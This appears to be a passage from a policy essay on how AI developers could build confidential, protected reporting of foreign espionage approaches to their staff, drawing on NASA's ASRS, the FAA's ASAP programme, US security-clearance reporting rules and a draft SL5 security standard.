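Suppose a developer copied the ASRS text, replacing NASA with an independent receiver and the FAA with the company. The engineer who ignored the $300 offer broke no rule, so they wouldn't need a waiver. The receiver would keep the engineer's name secret, because an invitation to talk about trends in AI training isn't evidence of a crime.

The researcher whose parents had a visit from two officials is also safe at first, since polite questions are probably not a crime. But the officials may come back and threaten the parents. NASA must refer any report with "information concerning criminal offenses", whether or not the reporter committed them. A second report about the threat could therefore send the researcher's name to the Justice Department, and fear of that may be why the researcher had kept quiet until then.

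The employee who wrote market reports for the front company would lose the waiver because, by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, doing outside work without asking was a choice, like putting the cup on the edge of the table. The receiver would probably also have to name the employee in a report to prosecutors, even though the employee refused the client's request for details of an unreleased model. Eisenbraun cites a NASA fact sheet that defined a criminal offence as a violation of Title 18, the main federal criminal code, and gave hijacking, smuggling and sabotage as examples. Title 18 also covers economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, so the client's request may itself be a crime.

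The employee who sent a confidential file under threat would fare worst. They would get no waiver because the act was deliberate, and their name would go to the company and the Justice Department, both of which could use the report as evidence.

These exclusions do little harm in aviation. A pilot who witnesses a hijacking can report it elsewhere, and few drug smugglers would report themselves to NASA under any rules. NASA tells pilots that reports of accidents and crimes "should not be submitted to ASRS". If an AI developer printed the same warning, an employee who had already sent a file to a stranger would read it as advice to keep quiet, and the stranger would ask for another file.

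### Do the reasons for excluding deliberate acts still hold?

The usual reason for excluding deliberate acts is deterrence. When Langhorne Bond tried to end the ASRS waiver, he argued that a regulator that can't act against every violator has "lost the deterrent effect" that enforcement needs. This is a good argument about people who are deciding whether to break a rule, because an employee who expects to be forgiven may be more willing to take a foreign client's money.

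The argument that the threat of dismissal deters employees is weaker for someone who has already sent a file. If the employee will lose the job for sending one file, sending a second adds little to the penalty, while confessing brings on the whole penalty at once. The threat then discourages the employee from stopping.

A rough calculation shows how much extra misconduct a developer could accept in exchange for early reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee who complies with a foreign state sends one file a month and has a 5% chance of being caught each month. Without protection nobody confesses, and the average employee sends 20 files before the company finds out. With protection, suppose half of them confess after the first file. The average falls to 10.5, so the number of employees who comply would have to rise by about 90% before the company lost more files than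 it would without protection.

The result depends heavily on how many staff confess. If one in ten does, the average falls only to 18.1 files, and a 10% rise in compliance would cancel the benefit. A promise that staff don't believe could therefore do more harm than good, because it might encourage a few opportunists without bringing in many confessions.

The calculation also treats all files as equally valuable. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. If the first file contains the weights of the company's best model, an early confession can't get them back, so deterrence should count for more in that case. But the company can cancel a stolen password within minutes of hearing about it. A developer that excluded every serious breach would lose the reports about passwords, where speed helps most.

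Exclusions also help a reporting system keep the public's trust. A hospital that protected a nurse who had abused a patient would deserve to lose that trust. Bond complained that pilots could "escape punishment even if the offense is committed in full public view". In *VA's Approach to Patient Safety*, the VA National Center for Patient Safety tells the public that the VA is not "blame free" and that intentionally unsafe acts can lead to punishment.

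Foreign approaches usually happen in private, so colleagues are less likely to see someone go unpunished over one. But if it became known that a developer had kept on an employee who gave files to a foreign state, customers and officials would want to know why. A rule published in advance and applied to everyone would be much easier to defend than a private favour to a valuable researcher. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to publish the limits and to keep the employee away from sensitive work for a time, but not necessarily to dismiss them.

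Hospitals and airlines also exclude deliberate acts because there is no error to learn from. Investigators at VA hospitals look for the cause of each mistake, such as a checklist that nobody can find, and then fix it. Using a screening checklist from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, they first check whether the event was a crime, patient abuse or the result of substance abuse. Such events fall outside the programme, and the hospital investigates them as disciplinary matters.

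This reason hardly applies to foreign approaches. An employee who complied knows what the client asked for, in what order, how it paid and perhaps which colleagues it mentioned, while an engineer who ignored the first message knows almost none of this. Frank Munley, a safety consultant who opposed Bond's plan, objected to punishment that "ignores the intent of the violator". In a foreign approach, the company also has to understand the intent of someone outside it, and the employee who complied is its best witness.

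### Two drafts for a developer

A cautious developer might protect only the report of an approach:

> The company will not punish anyone for receiving a foreign approach or for reporting one. This promise does not cover anything the employee did in response.

A more generous developer might also protect someone who had begun to comply:

> The company will not punish anyone for receiving or reporting a foreign approach. It will not dismiss an employee who replied, took money or handed something over, if they report this within 10 days of the first request for confidential material and before anyone at the company asks about it. This promise does not cover an employee who handed over model weights, recruited a colleague or lied in the report.

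Under both drafts, the receiver would tell the authorities what the foreign client did but would not volunteer the reporter's name. It could name the reporter if someone were in danger. Neither draft would bind courts or prosecutors.

The table compares the results, assuming that the last two employees report within the 10 days.

| Case | ASRS text | Approach only | Approach and limited compliance |
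| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unanswered offer | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The visit to relatives | Safe, but a report of a threat may send the name to prosecutors | Safe | Safe |
| The paid consultancy | No waiver, and the name probably goes to the company and prosecutors | The company may punish the outside work | Keeps the job |
| The handed-over file | No waiver, and the name goes to the company and prosecutors | The company may dismiss the employee | Keeps the job but loses access for a time |

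The cautious draft is better than the ASRS text for the researcher, who could report a threat without becoming a named witness. It gives the engineer no new reason to report but removes any worry about doing so. It also keeps the full penalty for anyone thinking of complying. It is the better draft if a developer believes that its staff will almost never comply, or that almost nobody who complies will confess.

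Its weakness is that it encourages half-truths. The employee who wrote the market reports could safely tell the company that a consultancy had asked about an unreleased model, but not that the consultancy had already paid for three reports. The company would block the consultancy and think the matter was over, but the consultancy could still use the payments to blackmail the employee. The employee who sent the file would have even less reason to mention it, and might not report the approach at all, because the company would first ask whether they had sent anything.

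Both of these employees gain from the generous draft. The company gains a full account, since an employee who leaves something out on purpose could lose their protection. The exclusion for falsehoods should cover only deliberate ones, as ASAP's does, because a frightened person will forget things. FAA policy for ASAP doesn't treat mistakes and accidental omissions as falsehoods.

The generous draft still leaves some people with good reason to stay silent, such as an employee who gave away model weights or someone who has been selling files for a year. If the company adds a smaller penalty for late reports, it will need a deadline of perhaps six months. Otherwise a willing spy could sell files for years, then report it and keep the job. The company should tell anyone who misses the deadline that it promises them nothing, and pay for a lawyer who can negotiate for them before they give their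 names.

An employee who acted under threat may need more than 10 days to report. ASAP offers a partial precedent. It normally rejects reports of deliberate violations, but the committee may accept one from a pilot who broke a rule in an in-flight emergency if that may have been the safest course. A developer could likewise accept a late report from someone who had reason to fear for a relative. It shouldn't let a threat excuse making a false report or recruiting a colleague, who would then be in the same danger. It also shouldn't promise in advance to forgive the loss of model weights under threat, since that would give foreign states more reason to threaten people, though it could still decide to be lenient afterwards.

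Foreign states can read the rule too. A client could ask for something trivial but confidential, wait until day 11, then tell the employee that the protection had run out. A smaller penalty for late reports would make this trick less effective, because the employee would still be better off confessing than sending another file. The company should include this example and its answer in its guidance, so that employees don't have to rely on the client's account of the rules.

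## Deciding whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory

ASRS is voluntary. A pilot who misses the 10-day deadline, or never writes to NASA, gives up the waiver but breaks no reporting rule. The closest existing system for foreign approaches is compulsory. The US government requires people with security clearances to report many of their foreign contacts, and those who don't may lose their clearance.

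An AI developer could write a similar duty into its employment contracts. It would probably be worth requiring staff to report requests for confidential information, but probably not foreign friends and relatives, because that requirement would fall mostly on staff from a few countries and produce thousands of reports about harmless relationships.

### What cleared staff must report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) contains the rules, which apply to government employees and contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* covers cleared staff at the nuclear companies the commission licenses, so the duty already applies at private firms.

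Everyone under Directive 3 must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. A foreign national is anyone who isn't a US citizen or national, so a colleague with a green card counts. Limited or casual contact in public is exempt. People with access to classified information must also report attempts to obtain it from them by trickery, blackmail, coercion or enticement. Those with Top Secret access must report more, including foreign bank accounts and foreign roommates who stay more than 30 days.

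Cleared staff must report a planned contact beforehand and any other contact "as soon as possible" after it starts. The directive's deadline of five business days applies only to travel. A job site's blog post, *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, argues that "as soon as possible" is harder to satisfy than a fixed number of days, because the official judging the delay already knows "what happened next". Some employers set their own deadline. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2026) gives staff at the nuclear weapons laboratory two working days for most reports.

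Cleared staff report to the agency that sponsors their clearance. A defence contractor's employee tells the company's facility security officer, according to *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out background checks. The sponsoring agency must then share relevant information with security, counterintelligence or law enforcement officials. Cleared staff are therefore reporting to the body that can take away their clearance, much as pilots in 1975 were supposed to report to the body that could suspend their licences.

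The rules are also hard to interpret. DCSA's page lists contact with "individuals of any foreign nationality" and mentions no exception for casual meetings. But the blog post cites a 2021 DCSA letter under which an exchange of personal information must be reported only if the person knows the foreigner's name and nationality, gives information that isn't expected to be public, and has repeated contact. A careful contractor could read both and still not know whether to report a neighbour. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, writes that unclear requirements frustrate staff and sometimes lead to allegations that they broke the rules.

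### How much credit a prompt report earns

Directive 4, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), governs decisions about who gets and keeps a clearance. Its guideline on foreign influence lists facts that count against a person and facts that may offset them. One offsetting fact is that the person "promptly complied with existing agency requirements regarding the reporting of contacts, requests, or threats" that came "from persons, groups, or organizations from a foreign country".

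This credit is much weaker than the FAA's waiver, because prompt reporting only "could mitigate" a concern about a clearance. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and the directive gives the person no right they can enforce in court.

Being a target also counts against people, because one of the listed concerns is that foreign representatives are "acting to increase the vulnerability of the individual". If the researcher whose parents were visited by two officials held a clearance, the visit could be a reason to doubt the researcher, and the prompt report would be a reason to stop doubting. If the researcher had a duty to report the visit and didn't, that would be a second reason for doubt.

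Directive 4 makes some allowance for people who report late. Officials should consider whether the person volunteered the information, and they may give credit to someone who corrected an omission promptly and "before being confronted with the facts". They may also let a person keep a clearance with a warning. The employee who wrote market reports for a front company would want an AI developer to guarantee very similar treatment rather than leave it to officials' discretion.

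In February 2026, the administrative judge in *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026) found no disqualifying preference for a foreign country but still denied a clearance because the applicant hadn't overcome the concern about foreign influence. The applicant had applied almost two and a half years earlier.

### How often cleared staff report

Little public information exists on how often cleared staff report foreign approaches, and the best figures cover other events, such as arrests and drug use. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) checked whether serious events that the Defense Department had recorded in other files between 2014 and 2017 had a matching report in the department's clearance database. The table gives ranges because the results depend on how strictly they matched the records.

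| Event | Share with no matching security report |
| --- | --- |
| Alleged sexual assault | 82% to 92% |
| Army criminal investigation | 66% to 73% |
| Positive drug test | 91% to 98% |
| Arrest | 86% to 93% |
| Discharge from the military for drugs | 65% to 99% |

These figures are alarming, but they are better evidence that organisations fail to pass on what they know than that individuals stay silent. They don't show that 90% of cleared staff hide things. The military sends positive drug tests to the person's commander within six days, so in those cases somebody in authority already knew and nobody entered a security report. About 190,000 of the roughly 200,000 people in the study were in the military, and most of the data predate Directive 3. Dickerhoof and colleagues note that unreported blackmail would be difficult to detect unless a friend or confidant mentioned it during a later background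 check.

Automated checks give a better idea of whether individuals report. The government now continuously searches criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble among cleared staff. It received about 190,000 alerts in fiscal 2022, and well over half concerned something nobody had reported, according to ClearanceJobs. About 8,000 of the cleared contractors with alerts, or 48%, hadn't reported the issue first, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process*. Most of the alerts were about crime or money.

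About half of those contractors reported something embarrassing before the government found it. That is respectable, but they may have known that an arrest or an unpaid debt would turn up in a database anyway, while an offer made over drinks at a conference would not.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has published two figures on how often employees report foreign approaches, though the employees didn't necessarily have security clearances. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment at a medium-sized company near Washington. Psychologists sent 300 randomly chosen employees three LinkedIn messages from a fake recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The messages were based on real ones, and each was more blatant than the last. At most 39% of the employees reported them. In March 2022 a real foreign talent programme emailed 57 of MITRE's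 own employees, and MITRE (2023) found that only three, or 5%, told its security team. Some of the others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it.

The experiment's messages escalated until they were hard to mistake, which may explain why more people reported them. Like the engineer who ignored the $300 offer, the 54 employees who didn't report the email seem to have been busy rather than frightened, so a promise not to punish them would have made little difference.

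A duty to report doesn't stop everyone from selling information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that, according to prosecutors, fake consulting companies persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. Other officials may have reported the same companies, so this doesn't prove that the duty failed, but the government evidently couldn't rely on it.

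### What changes when reporting is compulsory

A duty to report helps protect innocent employees from suspicion. If every employee must report a request for confidential information, reporting one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and colleagues have less reason to wonder what the reporter did to attract it. The duty also gives employees an easy way to end an awkward conversation. "I'd have to report that" is less insulting to a friendly consultant than "I think you may be a spy", and it will discourage a real spy more.

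Compulsory reporting can also make silence informative, but only if most people comply. Suppose a fake consultancy writes to 40 employees, one of them starts selling secrets, and the company later finds the list of recipients. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of the 39 innocent employees who report | Innocent employees who stay silent | Chance that a silent employee is the seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
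| 5% | about 37 | 1 in 38 |
| 90% | about 4 | 1 in 5 |

If only 5% report, as at MITRE in 2022, the company learns almost nothing when someone doesn't report. Compulsory reporting would also turn 37 innocent people into rule-breakers and give a manager who wanted to get rid of one of them an excuse. A developer therefore shouldn't require something that most decent employees will forget to do, such as reporting spam.

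The main drawback of compulsory reporting is that it makes lateness an offence. An employee who hesitates for three weeks over a foreign client's request has broken the reporting rule, even if they gave the client nothing. ClearanceJobs warns clearance holders that if they wait for automated checks to discover an event, officials may ask why they didn't report it. That is good advice on the first day, but someone who is already late may take it as a reason to hope that nobody finds out. The client can also threaten to reveal that the employee didn't report the request on time.

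Compulsory reporting doesn't have to be punitive, however. European aviation law combines compulsory reports with a ban on using them against the reporter. An AI developer that requires its staff to report has an even stronger obligation to adopt such a ban, because staff can no longer protect themselves by saying nothing.

A broad duty also produces many reports of harmless contacts. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and, in one year, half of them each report 10 foreign friends or relatives, while foreign states approach 20 employees. The receiver would get 15,000 reports of ordinary relationships, or 750 for every approach. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for two and a half analysts. A large developer could afford that, and the number would fall after the first year if employees had to update a report only when a relationship changed. But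 analysts who read hundreds of reports of ordinary relationships may stop reading closely and miss a report of an approach.

The problem would be worse at an AI developer than at most government agencies, because many of its researchers are foreign nationals. If the developer copied Directive 3's definition, an American engineer might have to report many of their friends at work.

### The burden on staff with family abroad

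The same contact rule creates much more work for some people than for others. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai may have to report parents, cousins, school friends and perhaps a spouse, while an engineer from Ohio whose friends and relatives are all American may have nothing to report. Reports under Directive 3 include each person's name, citizenship and occupation, and the nature and frequency of the contact.

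Henderson (2019) writes that the foreign-influence guideline affects many applicants, particularly naturalised citizens, children of immigrants, and people who marry or live with foreigners. Under Directive 4, officials also consider which country a contact lives in, including whether that country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. The government forbids discrimination by national origin in clearance decisions, but a rule worded the same for everyone can still burden some people far more than others.

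Part of that burden is a greater chance of breaking the rule by accident. Suppose everyone forgets to report 5% of reportable events. Someone with two such events a year has about a 10% chance of missing at least one, while someone with 20 has about a 64% chance. Both are equally careful, but the second will look much less reliable in the company's records.

Sandia requires all staff, even those without a clearance, to report "substantive contact" with any foreign national. It has reduced the burden a little by leaving family members out of its definition, but cleared staff must still report when a close relative moves to a country on its sensitive list.

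The one advantage of a broad rule is that the developer would know which employees have relatives in a given country, and could warn them quickly if that country's government started visiting the families of AI researchers. But the developer could get most of that benefit by warning everyone and inviting anyone who is worried to talk to the ombudsperson. It then wouldn't need a list of employees' relatives, which would be extremely useful to that government if it were stolen.

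Directive 3 might not cover the visit the company most needs to hear about. If the researcher's parents are foreign nationals, the researcher must report the relationship with them. But the officials contacted the parents, not the researcher, and asked polite questions without seeking secrets. The researcher could reasonably conclude from the directive that there was nothing new to report.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

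AI developers may soon adopt a contact rule of their own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force produced it and wants developers to be able to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. The task force thanks security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

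The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much access they give to the most important models and systems. Employees would sign stricter agreements at each higher level.

| Sensitivity level | What the agreement covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Also foreign contact reporting and limits on outside work |
| 4 | Also notice of travel, and an acknowledgement that critical operations need two people's approval |
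| 5 | Also special rules for people with custody of model weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The limits on outside work would cover the paid consultancy. But the draft doesn't define a foreign contact or set a deadline for reporting one, and leaves the detailed requirements to a separate framework document. Its personnel controls contain no assurances for people who report. They accompany an insider-threat programme that can suspend someone's access when "risk indicators emerge", and an employee may well wonder whether their own report would count as a risk indicator.

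Staff at the two lowest levels would have no duty to report foreign contacts. That would keep the number of reports down, but a foreign state might start with a recruiter or an assistant who knows which researchers are in debt. Thiergart and colleagues also list the screening of non-US citizens and staff in international offices as an open question. That question also affects reporting, because "foreign contact" has no obvious meaning for a French engineer in a London office.

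This is an early draft, so developers can still fill these gaps. They should do so before copying the government's rules, because staff will learn what the duty means from what happens to the first person who gets into trouble under it.

### A mixed rule

A developer could make a small number of reports compulsory and leave the rest voluntary. The duty should depend on what someone asks for, not where they come from, because a front company hides its nationality and an employee can't be expected to discover it. For example:

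> If someone outside the company whom you have met or replied to asks you for confidential information or access to our systems, you must tell the ombudsperson or the security team within 10 days. You may report anything else that worries you, but you don't have to. We will not punish you for reporting late if you report within six months and before anyone at the company asks you about it.

This wording covers blackmail and threats, since they usually come with a demand. It leaves out messages that an employee ignored. The company could collect those through a report button in its email system rather than by penalizing employees who don't report them. A report to the ombudsperson fulfills the duty, because otherwise everyone would have to report to the security team.

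The rule needs exceptions for customers with a right to the information and for regulators, lawyers and journalists. Directive 3 requires cleared staff to report journalists who seek classified information, but an AI developer with the same rule could find out which staff were talking to the press about its safety problems. A spy could exploit the exception by posing as a journalist, but if staff came to see the scheme as a way to catch whistleblowers, they would probably stop reporting other approaches too.

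The 10 days match the deadline for a full waiver, so employees have only one date to remember. Directive 4 gives credit to people who correct an omission before anyone confronts them, and the grace period for late reports guarantees that credit. It forgives only the delay. An employee who reported after four months would face no penalty if they had refused the client, but would still face the smaller penalty for a late confession if they had given the client a document.

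The company would need a separate amnesty when it introduces the rule, because some employees may have received a request months earlier and would be in breach on the rule's first day. The company could give them 90 days to report anything from before the rule began.

The next table compares the mixed rule with a duty modelled on Directive 3, with the company's secrets in place of classified information.

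| Case | Duty modelled on Directive 3 | Mixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unanswered offer | Must report if the engineer suspects foreign intelligence | May report |
| The visit to relatives | Must report the relationship with the parents, but perhaps not the visit | May report |
| The paid consultancy | Must report the request for training details as soon as possible | Must report that request within 10 days |
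| The handed-over file | Must report the stranger's demand as soon as possible | Must report the demand within 10 days, with six months' grace for the delay |

The mixed rule lets the researcher with worried parents choose whether to report, but a researcher who does report can't truthfully tell colleagues that everyone has to. A compulsory rule would make that true, but the company would have to be willing to punish a researcher who stayed silent to protect their parents, and the foreign officials could use that threat as well.

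The company could provide some of the same cover by having the ombudsperson meet everyone in a sensitive job once a year and ask whether anything about their outside contacts worries them. Since everyone would have the meeting, nobody could infer anything from seeing the researcher go in. The ombudsperson should also hold short conversations with randomly chosen staff throughout the year, so that the researcher could ask for one without standing out instead of waiting months for the annual meeting.

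## Handling a report when the danger is a person

NASA can return the identification strip to a pilot and keep no record of who filed the report because others can usually learn from the event without knowing who reported it. If pilots on two flights with similar call signs keep answering each other's instructions, the airline can renumber one flight without knowing which pilot complained. After a foreign approach, the danger is a person who may write, phone or visit again. Someone at the AI developer has to know which employee that person is interested in. Otherwise nobody can advise the employee, watch for attacks on their accounts, or limit what they could be forced to hand over under threat.

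ASAP, the airlines' internal reporting programme, is a closer model than ASRS. The people who handle an ASAP report can know who wrote it, and the airline, its staff and the FAA try to agree on what to do.

### Why removing the name protects so little

Suppose a team of eight researchers includes one person from country X, and two officials there visit that person's parents. The ombudsperson tells the team only that officials in country X have visited a colleague's relatives. The other seven immediately know who the colleague is. The table uses invented numbers to show how vague a warning has to be to conceal someone's identity.

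| How the warning describes the reporter | Employees who fit |
| --- | --- |
| A member of the team with relatives in country X | 1 |
| A member of the research department with relatives in country X | 9 |
| An employee with relatives in country X | 40 |
| An employee with relatives abroad | 1,100 |

The vaguest version hides the researcher well, but staff from country X can't learn from it that their parents may be targeted next. Colleagues could also identify the researcher from things the table leaves out, such as who has just cancelled a trip home. Reports of computer break-ins are harder to anonymize than reports from pilots, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017).

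No wording of a warning can hide the researcher from the officials, who know whose parents they visited. If they visited only one family and the company warned its staff about such visits a week later, they could guess who had reported it. The company could wait until several families had reported visits, but other staff would go unwarned in the meantime. It would do better to cover family visits in the training every employee gets, before anyone reports one, so that the officials can't connect the warning to a particular visit.

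### How an ASAP committee works

Suppose a pilot drifts to 10,400 feet and reports it through the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program. The programme manager logs the report and sends it to a committee of an airline manager, a pilots' representative and an FAA inspector. The programme manager may remove the pilot's name for the first reading so that opinions of the pilot don't influence the decision. But according to the FAA's *Lessons Learned and Best Practices for ERC Members* (2025), the date and the aircraft's tail number should stay, because the inspector needs them to check whether air traffic control has also reported the drift. The programme keeps the pilot's identity from people outside the committee but doesn't promise anonymity within it.

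The committee checks whether an exclusion applies and may interview the pilot. The members then agree on a remedy, such as a simulator session, which should not appear in the pilot's personnel file. Once the pilot completes it, the committee closes the report and tells the pilot the outcome. If the pilot refuses, the committee removes the report from the programme and the FAA may investigate the drift.

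Consensus doesn't require every member to get the remedy they wanted. If the airline asks for two simulator sessions and the pilots' representative wants only a conversation, they may be able to reach consensus on one session. The FAA also tells senior managers on every side not to overrule their own representative, and warns that a programme in which they do will "ultimately fail".

When the committee can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member alone decides whether to accept the report. But any of the three parties can leave the programme at any time, for any reason, which gives the union more power than its one seat suggests. If one does, reports already in progress keep their protection. An AI developer should copy this rule so that an employee who has already confessed doesn't lose protection because of a later dispute between the parties.

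The committee's secrecy depends on its members. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for protection under the Aviation Safety Action Program, and the committee accepted their report. The Transportation Department's auditors found that the committee's FAA member had previously flown for the same airline. Another FAA inspector, who thought the pilots had been reckless, complained about the decision. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), the FAA member got a copy of the complaint and gave it to the committee's airline and union members, saying they were entitled to see it. The auditors called the disclosure inappropriate.

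AI research is a small field, so a developer's committee would often include a friend or former colleague of someone involved in a report. That member should have to step aside, and the developer should appoint substitutes in advance.

### Why pilots left their programmes

By the end of 2008, airlines and other operators had almost 170 of these programmes, but pilots at four airlines had stopped taking part. The table is based on the auditors' report and AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

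| Pilots' employer | When the programme stopped | What they disagreed about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta | December 2006 | Interviews and extra flying tests for pilots who reported |
| American | Late 2008 | Discipline based on information from outside the report |
| US Airways | Late 2008 | How the airline treated pilots who reported |
| Comair | Late 2008 | How the airline treated pilots who reported |

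Delta's pilots were out of the airline's reporting programme for more than two years and returned in January 2009 under a revised agreement. By May, the FAA said that US Airways had restored its programme and that American was restoring its own.

The pilots' unions and the airlines both said they supported ASAP. The US Airways pilots' union accused the airline of diluting the immunity provisions until they were useless, as Defense Daily reported, while airlines denied using the programme to punish pilots. At American, a union representative objected to a system that "labels our pilots as reckless", according to AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped*, and management wanted to keep the wording. The dispute may also have been partly about contract negotiations. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that American's programme ended during these talks, when each side had reasons to look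 tough.

The FAA's current policy largely settles American's question in the airlines' favour, because a company may still discipline a pilot using information it obtained independently. An AI developer would be promising more than airlines have to if its waiver covered payments its security team had already found.

Pilots and managers also disagreed about what counts as punishment. The airlines regarded an extra flying test, or check ride, as a way to correct a problem. Many pilots saw it as a penalty, according to their union, and the auditors treated this as a misunderstanding of the programme. The pilots' view was reasonable, because a pilot could fail the test and could have avoided it by keeping quiet. An AI researcher who loses access to a project after reporting a foreign approach will probably see that as a penalty too, whatever the company calls it.

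The auditors also found the opposite problem. Committee members were often reluctant to recommend even training when the pilot's report was the only evidence, because they feared discouraging other pilots from reporting. A developer's committee could make the same mistake by leaving a threatened employee with full access to model weights because any restriction might look unfair.

In those years an agreement expired unless all three parties renewed it every two years. William Voss, who led the Flight Safety Foundation, thought this made it too easy to derail a programme. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, replied that the parties needed to renew their trust as people changed. The FAA has since let the programmes continue without renewal, subject to a review every two years. This also seems better for a developer, since a scheme that lapsed during a pay dispute would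 leave threatened employees with nowhere to report.

A safety reporting programme can collapse if staff stop believing in it. In August 2010 Comair's mechanics left a programme they had joined two years earlier. Their union, the IAM, said it no longer had "any faith" that anyone would run the programme by the rules, according to AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010). In its own statement, *District 142 Pulls Out of Flawed Comair ASAP Program*, the union accused the company of punishing mechanics who reported problems. This is only the union's account, but a scheme that depends on staff confidence can fail even if the company is right.

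Comair also learned that a court could order the release of the committee's files. After one of its jets crashed in Kentucky in August 2006, killing 49 of the 50 people on board, a federal judge upheld an order to release ASAP reports. The judge reasoned that Congress could have protected such reports but never had. A developer's committee should therefore write down as little as it can. It needs to record its decision and the date of the next review, but can leave out personal details such as the address of someone's parents.

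### Filling the seats at an AI developer

Most AI developers have no union to fill the staff seat. ASAP doesn't strictly require one, since the FAA allows a representative of an "employee group" instead. The FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) lists the Mayo Clinic, Madison Square Garden and Baxter Healthcare, all of which operate aircraft, so ASAP has evidently spread well beyond large airlines. It isn't clear whether staff at these three have unions. An operator can also get help running its programme from an outside body such as the Air Charter Safety Foundation.

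A developer could fill the staff seat in several ways.

| Who takes the staff seat | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An elected employee | Colleagues chose this person | The company can dismiss them, and the reporter may know them |
| A lawyer for the reporter | Owes loyalty to the reporter | Doesn't speak for other staff |
| Someone from a professional society or outside union | Doesn't depend on the company for a job | May know little about AI work |

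An elected employee is probably the best choice for most reports, if the company promises not to dismiss representatives for what they do on the committee. Staff should elect several, so that a reporter can choose one from another department. The researcher whose parents had a visit may not want any colleague to know, and should be able to choose an outsider instead. Representatives should see only the cases they sit on.

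The developer also has no equivalent of the FAA, which decides when the committee can't agree. If the company made those decisions, the staff representative would only be an adviser. The company and the staff representatives could instead jointly choose an outside arbiter, perhaps a retired judge. The security team would still need to act alone in an emergency, for example to lock a stolen account. It could have that power for 72 hours, after which any restriction on the reporter would need the committee's agreement or the arbiter's approval.

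The ombudsperson can do the work of the ASAP manager, receiving reports and staying in touch with the people who filed them, but shouldn't also vote on the company's behalf. The FAA calls it "not ideal" for one person to do both jobs, and an employee who confides in the ombudsperson should not later learn that the ombudsperson argued management's case.

### False and incomplete reports

NASA warns researchers in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't check whether the reports it receives are true. Some are probably wrong. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, counted 887 replies to alerts that NASA sent over ten years, and the recipient disputed the facts in 21% of the replies. The 21% isn't an error rate, because an airport may dispute an accurate report to avoid paying for a repair. But NASA can tolerate errors because an alert is only a request to look. An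 airport loses an hour if its technician checks a runway light that was reported broken and finds it working.

A developer can use unverified reports for similar purposes, but not for every decision it has to make.

| Use of an unverified report | Is the report enough on its own? |
| --- | --- |
| Offer the reporter advice | Yes |
| Warn staff about a method of approach | Usually |
| Block messages from an outside firm | Yes, if the company can quickly undo it |
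| Limit the reporter's access | Only briefly, while someone checks |
| Act against a colleague named in the report | No |
| Give the reporter more access or trust | No |

The last row matters because a recruited employee may file a report as cover. Suppose the employee with the paid consultancy has agreed to keep working for the client. They report the client's first message but leave out the payments. Colleagues now think the employee is careful, and the security team's questions may reveal what the team already knows. A foreign service could also tell its recruit to report a front company it no longer needs.

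The company can reduce the value of this trick by never giving anyone extra access for reporting and by not telling reporters what else it has found. It could also compare every report with its own access logs. ASAP committees can reopen a closed report if new evidence shows that they should have excluded it, and a developer should keep the same right.

An AI lab shouldn't treat every inconsistency between a report and the logs as a sign of spying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 reporters is a recruit, and that a check of the logs flags 80% of recruits and 10% of honest reporters. Out of 100 reporters, the check would flag about ten honest ones and probably the recruit, so a flagged reporter would have only about a 1 in 13 chance of being a recruit. That justifies another conversation and a closer look at the logs, but not a suspension, because most of the people flagged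 will have forgotten something or felt ashamed.

False accusations need a different procedure. An employee may accuse a colleague out of rivalry or prejudice, or because a foreign intelligence service wants to get rid of a good security engineer. ASRS avoids most of this problem by concentrating on "WHY" and not "WHO", as its director, Hooey, explained in an April 2021 talk, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*. ASAP does handle reports that implicate colleagues. If a captain's report suggests that the first officer broke a rule, the committee can invite the first officer to file one too.

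That invitation works in a cockpit, where both pilots know what happened. But it would warn a spy, who could then destroy evidence, and it might frighten an innocent employee who was reported because somebody disliked their accent. The company should therefore first look quietly for independent evidence, such as messages or downloads, and limit the search to what the accusation describes. The colleague's nationality can't count as evidence. If the company finds nothing within a few weeks, it should stop searching and add nothing to the colleague's record. It should still protect an accuser who was honestly mistaken, but not one who lied.

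### What became of the plan to copy ASRS for cybersecurity

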